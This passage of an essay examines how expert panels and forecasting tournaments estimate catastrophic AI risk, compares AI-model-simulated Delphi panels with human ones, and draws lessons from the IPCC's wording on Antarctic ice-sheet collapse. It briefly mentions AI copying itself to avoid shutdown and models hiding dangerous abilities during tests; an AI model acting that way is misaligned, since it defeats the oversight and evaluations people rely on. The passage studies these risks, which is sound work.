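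The choice of experts may also affect the probabilities. The Delphi participants rated only risks they said they knew about, with between 34 and 163 people rating each one. According to the study, people who specialise in a danger tend to be worried by it, and domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But experts don't always give the more alarming answer, since the superforecasters on the forecasting panel thought the smaller disaster was more likely than the experts did.

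The Delphi experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and divided it evenly would put 20 per cent on catastrophe. If a quarter of a panel did that and everyone else said zero, the average would be 5 per cent. Even with precautions, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. It is hard to believe that careful experts independently arrived at a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe from each of these by 2030. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the forecasting panel reports medians.

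Nobody has asked both panels the same question, so we don't know how much each of these contributes. Asking the Delphi experts the forecasting panel's question about 50 deaths would be an easy way to find out.

The Delphi study reports that its results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since estimates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent would count as consistent. The study also describes 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks and warns that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk across it. Its public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. A 10 per cent risk of a million deaths surely would be intolerable, but a regulator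 should not trigger mandatory measures because a risk scored 11 per cent on this scale rather than 9.

### Percentages or odds

The most worrying evidence about these numbers comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100, and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same sample again, this time showing them examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

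The answer for AI had fallen from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. A programme that halves the chance of a £50 billion disaster is worth £500 million at the first probability and about £830 at the second.

The new form both asked for odds and added examples, so it is unclear which of the two changed the answers. People answering in percentages may feel that 1% is about the lowest sensible answer. People who have just read about lightning, and about a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president, may assume that the right answer is similarly small. Neither form is good evidence of what people really think, since most of them probably had no number in mind until the form suggested one.

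Experts have usually thought about the subject beforehand, which should make them less sensitive to a question's format. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, guessed that the format affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less than the public. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was nearly a millionfold, so a smaller effect could still be large. The tournament's participants also had other cues, since their briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

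Small differences in wording can also mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. Predicting that 30 per cent of people will choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a few colleagues to call it rapid. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after critics pointed out an error involving this framing.

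One of the critics also objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), that the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI, whereas the institute summarises it as AI that is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If the critic is right, anyone who expected less than near-human-level AI had no scenario to choose, and the 2 per cent for slow progress is not a figure for low progress.

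### How accurate the forecasters have been

To cross-validate Cooke's method of weighting experts, analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the weighted panel on the rest. Cooke and Abigail Colson did this in 2017 for 33 studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of them on a score that combines calibration and information, although equal weighting did better on calibration alone. This is decent evidence that an expert's accuracy carries over to similar questions, but it doesn't show whether accuracy in predicting next year's test scores carries over to predicting a loss of control.

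The 2022 tournament offers a partial check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
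| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four questions alone favours the experts by a factor of 2 to 4. Multiplying these factors gives about 65, but this is valid only if the outcomes are independent. Faster progress than expected would produce all four, so the fair combined factor is probably nearer to 2 to 4.

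The experts' higher expectations for AI proved more accurate than the superforecasters' lower ones, but this may not mean that the experts are more likely to be right about catastrophe. Specialists may expect more from their own field than outsiders do, which can also make them less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

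Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to consult a panel rather than a single famous researcher, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. A failure that has never been observed has no trend to extend, so the formulas offer no alternative to forecasters' judgment.

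The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their views of the long-term risks. Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would therefore do little to settle which long-run estimate to believe.

Participants who were best at predicting *other people's* forecasts gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. This may be a sign of good judgement, or it may only mean that people with conventional views find it easier to guess what others think. People who gave a high probability to a catastrophe caused by AI also tended to give high probabilities to ones caused by engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so these estimates may partly reflect how dangerous a person finds the world in general.

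Better seed questions are possible. The current panel has predicted the FBI's figures for cybercrime losses and when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count towards the second question because the models had already been released. An expert who had correctly predicted government intervention could therefore still lose marks.

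The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown is much closer to a loss of control. Unfortunately, most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030, as does the tournament's next batch. The forecast in the running example runs only to the end of that year, so the scores will come too late to be much help in assessing it.

### Language models in place of experts

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models in place of human experts, as SaferAI did. Five copies of a model, each given a different role such as malware analyst or compliance officer, took part in a Delphi exercise that another copy facilitated.

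Since nobody knows the true value of most risks, Lorenz and Fritz first tried quantities they could check. They hid an AI system's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and had the panel estimate it from the results of other systems. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other systems. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the models had been using what they knew about the systems as well as the pattern in the numbers.

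They then used language models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how much AI of different abilities would help criminals develop malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's came within 5 points of one panel's. In another, on ransomware, the models agreed well with humans about probabilities but less well about open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers.

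The models' estimates of the typical ransom were too low at first. Their written reasoning showed that most of the artificial experts had multiplied the briefing's typical payment of $550,000 by its 30 per cent chance that a victim would pay, although the question was about the payment when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got answers much closer to the humans'. To do the same with a human panel, they would have had to reconvene it.

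The results were worst on questions that required long extrapolation, as questions about unseen failures do. On these, the models diverged from the humans and from each other. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, the two models' estimates for the year 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

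Five artificial experts played by one model don't really provide five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, different roles played by one model began 2.4 points apart on average and ended 0.5 points apart after discussion. The same role played by two different models began 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 points apart. A reader who saw only one model's final answers would think the panel had reached a solid consensus. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the disagreement between models.

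Language models may still prove to be good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that language models had matched superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objected that the human scores came from a single survey in July 2024, as *The copier line* recounts. But ForecastBench, like the cybersecurity tests, uses questions whose answers eventually become known. For a loss of control, a panel of language models seems most useful for testing how a question is worded before human experts answer it. Researchers could try twenty wordings in an afternoon, find the ambiguous ones, and give the experts a clear one.

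### Uses the numbers can bear

Comparisons between one panel's estimates are more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, because the same people answered in the same format and some of their errors should cancel. The Delphi experts thought that pragmatic precautions would cut the risk posed by dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent. A minister could doubt both figures and still take seriously the view that precautions would remove nearly half of the risk. However, according to the study, the experts may have imagined different precautions because they were given only a short description. The forecasting panel's results are similarly good evidence that experts think rapid progress is more dangerous, though worlds with rapid progress may also differ from slower ones in other ways that affect the risk.

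Rankings of closely rated risks are less reliable because their intervals overlap. The 95 per cent interval is 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for the concentration of power, which averaged 18 per cent. These intervals include only the variation from having a limited number of experts, not any error from a misleading scale.

Absolute figures can support a decision if every believable figure would lead to the same one. Suppose a government values each life at £1 million. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would cost £800 trillion, and at the forecasting panel's lowest figure, 0.08 per cent by 2030, the expected loss is £640 billion. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth £6.4 billion, so at a price of £100 million it would be worth funding even if the panel's figure were 60 times too high. But if the true probability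 were 1 in 30 million, removing the entire risk would be worth only £27 million, and the programme would not be worth its price. Anyone who relies on the panel is therefore assuming that experts' answers are much less sensitive to the form of the question than the public's were.

None of these panels estimated the running example. The forecasting panel asked about something far deadlier, and the Delphi study's misalignment category covers harms that involve no loss of control at all. Their figures for 2030 run from 0.08 per cent to about 17, which is too wide a range to tell a panel whether its own 2 per cent is sensible. The panel can at least find out how much of its answer comes from the form. It could ask half of its experts for a percentage and half for odds in the first round, show everyone the difference before the discussion, and publish the result. With invented figures:

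> In the first round, the median was 2 per cent among experts who answered in percentages and 1 in 400 among those who answered in odds. After discussing the difference, all the experts gave a second estimate in both forms, and the median was 1 per cent.

If the probability of the £50 billion disaster is 1 in 400, the £100 million programme against it is worth only about £63 million. At 1 per cent, it is worth £250 million. A minister who saw only the second-round figure would fund the programme without knowing that the experts' median estimate had started out too low to justify the cost.

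## Whether high stakes should change the wording: the case of ice-sheet collapse

A panel deciding between 1 in 100 and 1 in 400 might publish the higher probability because a loss of control over AI would be so terrible, or the lower one to avoid seeming alarmist. Climate scientists have faced a similar choice for decades over the Antarctic ice sheet. Nobody has observed an ice sheet collapse at the speed and scale they fear.

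About a third of the Antarctic ice sheet rests on bedrock far below sea level, and floating ice shelves slow its flow into the ocean (DeConto et al., 2021). If a shelf breaks up where the bedrock slopes downwards inland, the edge of the ice may retreat into thicker ice, which flows faster and causes further retreat. Some researchers think that tall ice cliffs would then collapse under their own weight. West Antarctica is the most vulnerable part, and losing all its ice would raise sea levels by about 5 metres.

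### From "very unlikely" to "cannot be ruled out"

The IPCC has changed its wording in every major report since 2001. The ranges below are for the highest-emissions scenarios and are only roughly comparable, because they use slightly different dates and methods.

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Up to 0.88 m | "Very unlikely", and left out of the range |
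| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Left out of the range, with no likelihood |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Medium confidence that it would add no more than "several tenths of a metre" |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | A total rise "approaching 2 m" cannot be ruled out (low confidence) |

The top of the IPCC's projected range for sea-level rise fell by 29 cm between 2001 and 2007, partly because scientists had become less sure how the ice sheets would behave. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had sped up in ways that the models could not reproduce, so the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) left future acceleration out of its range. The report gave an example in which faster flow would add another 10 to 20 cm, but scientists understood the process too poorly to say how likely this was.

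Many reporters took the lower figure as good news. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, a member of the German delegation that helped approve the summary, disagreed on the blog RealClimate (2007). He estimated that faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more to the 59 cm, and that extra warming from the carbon cycle could add about 15 cm, for a total of 94 cm. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise. The IPCC had disclosed the omission in the heading of its table, but the heading was much harder to repeat than "18 to 59 cm".

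O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute the gap partly to missing science and partly to how the IPCC selected its authors and how those authors worked together in their writing groups. When a report gives no probability, readers can't tell whether nobody could have estimated one or this particular committee couldn't agree.

In 2013 the IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise this century left out a collapse of the Antarctic ice that rests below sea level. The IPCC said that only such a collapse could push the rise substantially above that range. It estimated the extra rise if a collapse began, with "medium confidence that it would not exceed several tenths of a metre", but gave no probability that one would begin. A 2016 IPCC poster showed this estimate beside a new study in which Antarctica alone could add more than a metre by 2100.

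The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gave the likely range of sea-level rise with medium confidence, then added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". A dashed curve on the summary's graph shows the effect of these processes. It marks the 83rd percentile of the projections that include them, so about one in six of those projections is higher still. Readers could easily mistake the curve for a worst case.

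The IPCC calls cases like ice-sheet collapse "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which it defines as those whose probability is "low or not well known". The name is poor because an unknown probability may turn out to be high, and most readers will see "low-likelihood" and never look up the definition. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by IPCC authors, more accurately describes rapid ice loss as having "unknown likelihood", and notes that low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in the opposite.

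Still, the 2021 format was an improvement. It put the uncertain projection in the main graph, next to the better-supported one, and IPCC authors writing about climate impacts could use it to test plans for coastal defences. In 2007 a planner would have had to build that projection from a few sentences of text.

### What the experts said when asked for numbers

Between the last two reports, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists for the probabilities that the IPCC had not given (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). They used Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. They combined the results with existing projections of sea-level rise from warming oceans, glaciers and water stored on land.

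| Rise by 2100 | Median | 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets only, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 53 cm | 81 cm |
| Ice sheets only, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 112 cm | 178 cm |
| Total, 2°C of warming | 69 cm | 98 cm | 126 cm |
| Total, 5°C of warming | 111 cm | 174 cm | 238 cm |

The IPCC's likely range stops at the 83rd percentile. Bamber and colleagues argue that this hides the outcomes that matter most to anyone managing the risk. With 5°C of warming, the 83rd percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2200 is 2.5 metres, and the 95th is 7.5 metres. A city that planned for the first figure would be unprepared for a rise three times as large, which has at least a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

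These figures are less certain than they look. Only eight of the experts did well enough on the 16 seed questions to receive any weight, and the cut-off that gave the best score would have left two. The researchers chose a lower cut-off to keep experts from both workshops, which made the ranges somewhat wider. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that Antarctic projections depend considerably on how analysts interpret experts' answers, particularly in the tails. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns more generally that the conditions for good elicitation are hard to meet for "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly understood processes", a description that would also fit a loss of control over AI.

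Research has not steadily narrowed the range either. Experts in the 2018 exercise were more uncertain than those in a similar one six years earlier, because scientists had found new ways the ice could fail. In 2024, researchers reported that a rapid collapse of Thwaites, a huge West Antarctic glacier, was highly unlikely this century. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) presents this as a challenge to the IPCC's extreme projection, though the researchers still expect the ice to retreat rapidly. We don't yet know whether the 2013 sentence was too reassuring or the 2021 sentence was too alarming.

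### Do scientists understate?

In 2007 the climate scientist James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" kept his colleagues from speaking plainly about rapid ice loss, and that projections wrongly assumed a steady response to warming. If the ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level in one decade and the amount doubled every ten years, the total after nine decades would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256, or 511 cm. Hansen could not prove that the loss would double every decade, but he thought this was a far better guess than a linear response.

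In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) think that scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's temperature projections were more accurate, and its first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

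This is decent evidence that the IPCC underestimated sea-level rise, but weak evidence that reticence was the reason. Models that leave out fast ice flow will give low estimates however willing scientists are to report alarming results. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, finds the case for reticence unconvincing. He thinks scientists instead prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Timid authors need encouragement to speak up, while authors who report only what their models contain need a prominent place in the report for what the models leave out, as the IPCC provided in 2021.

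Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, looked for caution in the wording of the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science, counting 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms. In the report's summary for policymakers, 59 per cent of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58 per cent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative".

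A count can't show that, because "medium confidence" may be exactly what the evidence deserves. It also ignores which claim each term qualifies. The 2013 sentence about Antarctica counts as cautious because it has only medium confidence, but its claim, that the extra rise would stay small, is reassuring. Writers who were more cautious about the danger might have had *less* confidence in that claim.

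Climate sensitivity offers clearer evidence of softened wording. In 2007 the IPCC gave a "likely" (66–100%) range of 2 to 4.5°C and wrote only that higher values could not be excluded. Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, assumed a 66 per cent chance for that range and split the remaining 34 per cent equally between lower and higher values. This gave a 17 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C, about the same as the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. He thought "cannot be excluded" sounded like a risk that a company lists in its stock prospectus but doesn't believe in.

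Socolow asked one of the report's leaders, Martin Manning, why the IPCC hadn't used the number. Manning replied that some authors considered such high values "very unlikely", while others thought the upper end too hard to determine. The phrase covered a disagreement between estimates of roughly 5 and 17 per cent, and a policymaker would have learned much more from hearing about it.

### When the alarm is wrong

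Warnings that don't come true may also do harm. Schmidt criticises researchers who predicted an imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve with little basis in physics. By 2021 there had still been no practically ice-free September, and the IPCC expected the first by 2050. High projections can also be costly before anyone knows whether they are right. Mathieu Morlighem, one of the Thwaites researchers, told SciTechDaily that planners use them to decide whether to build sea walls or relocate people.

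Evidence that false alarms reduce trust comes mostly from weather warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt roads after forecasts of ice. False alarms reduced their trust only modestly, and people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

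People hear many tornado warnings and can learn to ignore them, but they will find out only once whether AI systems escaped human control by the end of 2030, so the evidence from tornado warnings may not transfer well. It still suggests a reason to prefer numbers. If nothing happens, people can fairly call "AI is about to escape our control" a false alarm, but not "a 2 per cent chance".

### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

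In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs *a* and wrongly rejecting it costs *b*. Accepting it is better when its probability *p* satisfies

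(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The 2013 claim that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level was made with "medium confidence". For the owner of a beach café, wrongly trusting the claim might be as bad as wrongly doubting it, so any probability above 50 per cent is enough to rely on it. For the operator of a coastal nuclear power station, wrongly trusting it might be 99 times as bad as wrongly doubting it, so the operator should want 99 per cent. Neither can compare "medium confidence" with their threshold, because it doesn't specify a probability.

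Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that this is why scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can't know everyone who will rely on their work, or how much a mistake would harm each of them, so they should report probabilities and let others decide. Bamber and colleagues come close to this. With 5°C of warming, the café owner can plan for the median rise of 1.1 metres, and the power station's operators for the 99th percentile of 3.3 metres.

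Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey seems right about a single person's belief, but published probabilities also depend on choices about method. The ice-sheet researchers widened their published range by choosing a cut-off that kept eight experts instead of two. They gave representation as their reason, but someone else might make the same choice because underestimating sea-level rise would be worse than overestimating it.

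Katie Steele (2012) identified a different problem for Jeffrey. Scientists who advise governments often have to translate their beliefs into an official scale that may not fit them. Suppose an IPCC author thinks the chance of a 2-metre rise is between 8 and 12 per cent. "Very unlikely" (0–10%) might be too reassuring, while "unlikely" (0–33%) would allow a reader to imagine 30 per cent. The author has to decide which mistake would be worse, which is a value judgement. The confidence scale leaves even more room for value judgements because it has only five levels and no formula for choosing between them.

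Steele's argument works well against a fixed set of words but less well against numbers. An author could write "8 to 12 per cent", as the IPCC's guidance allows. Rounding still involves a choice, but few decisions will depend on whether a panel rounds 2.4 per cent to 2.

Gregor Betz (2013) defended the ideal of value-free science in another way. Scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a wider range or saying only that something is possible. They then run almost no risk of being wrong, so they no longer have to weigh the consequences of error. "Cannot be ruled out" is such a claim. But it is nearly useless to a planner, as Socolow's example shows, because it is true whether the risk is one in six or one in a million.

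Hedging also doesn't determine which possibilities to mention. The ice-sheet experts thought extra snowfall might offset much of the ice loss, and the IPCC could have given that possibility equal prominence. It emphasised the 2-metre rise because the consequences would be so serious. That is a value judgement, but a harmless one, since it doesn't change any probabilities.

High stakes are therefore a good reason to report an improbable outcome, study it harder and describe the tail in detail, but not to raise the stated probability or choose a more frightening word for it. A minister who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a £50 billion disaster will value a programme that halves that chance at £500 million. If the panel believes 2 per cent but publishes 4 because the disaster would be so bad, the minister will value the programme at £1 billion, which counts the same damage twice. Schmidt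 adds the practical objection that nobody knows what effect such attempts to steer the public will have.

### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could copy the 2021 format and present its better-supported estimate beside its more uncertain one. It should probably not copy the label "low-likelihood" for an outcome whose probability it doesn't know, or write "cannot be ruled out" when its members have numbers in mind.

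Alignment researchers have much less to go on than ice scientists do. They have no earlier case of AI escaping human control, and no law that limits how bad one could be. Physics limits what ice can do, and West Antarctica can't raise the sea by more than about 5 metres. Ice scientists also have a record of past warm periods. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was roughly 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, sea levels were likely 5 to 10 metres higher than today. Even so, the past is an imperfect guide. Near the end of the last ice age the sea rose by perhaps 0.4 to 0.5 metres a decade for a time, but the northern ice sheets had been about 20 times as large as West Antarctica's is now.

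Sea-level rise is also a quantity, so planners can choose a height from the distribution and build to it. The failure in the running example either happens or doesn't, so it has no 95th percentile. A panel can report the spread of its members' probabilities, but that measures their disagreement, not the severity of the failure.

The charge of understatement is harder to test for AI than for climate science. Brysse and colleagues could compare old projections with measurements from tide gauges and satellites. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show that they underestimated the chance of catastrophe. Some researchers have reasons to exaggerate the risk, such as funding and attention, while others work for companies that would prefer a lower estimate. An AI panel therefore can't assume that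 it understates the risk and add a few percentage points to compensate.

The illustrative panel of twenty experts could follow Socolow's advice and report its disagreement:

> We each estimated the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible. Half of us put it between 0.5 and 6 per cent. Three of us put it above 10 per cent, including one at 30, because they expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically and models to hide dangerous abilities during tests. We all have low confidence in our figures. We report the higher ones because the harm could be permanent, but we have not raised any figure for that reason.

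A minister who reads this can ask the three worried members what evidence would change their minds, and can fund tests of whether models hide their abilities. If the panel had written only that a loss of control "cannot be ruled out", the minister would not have known that anyone put the probability as high as 30 per cent, or why.
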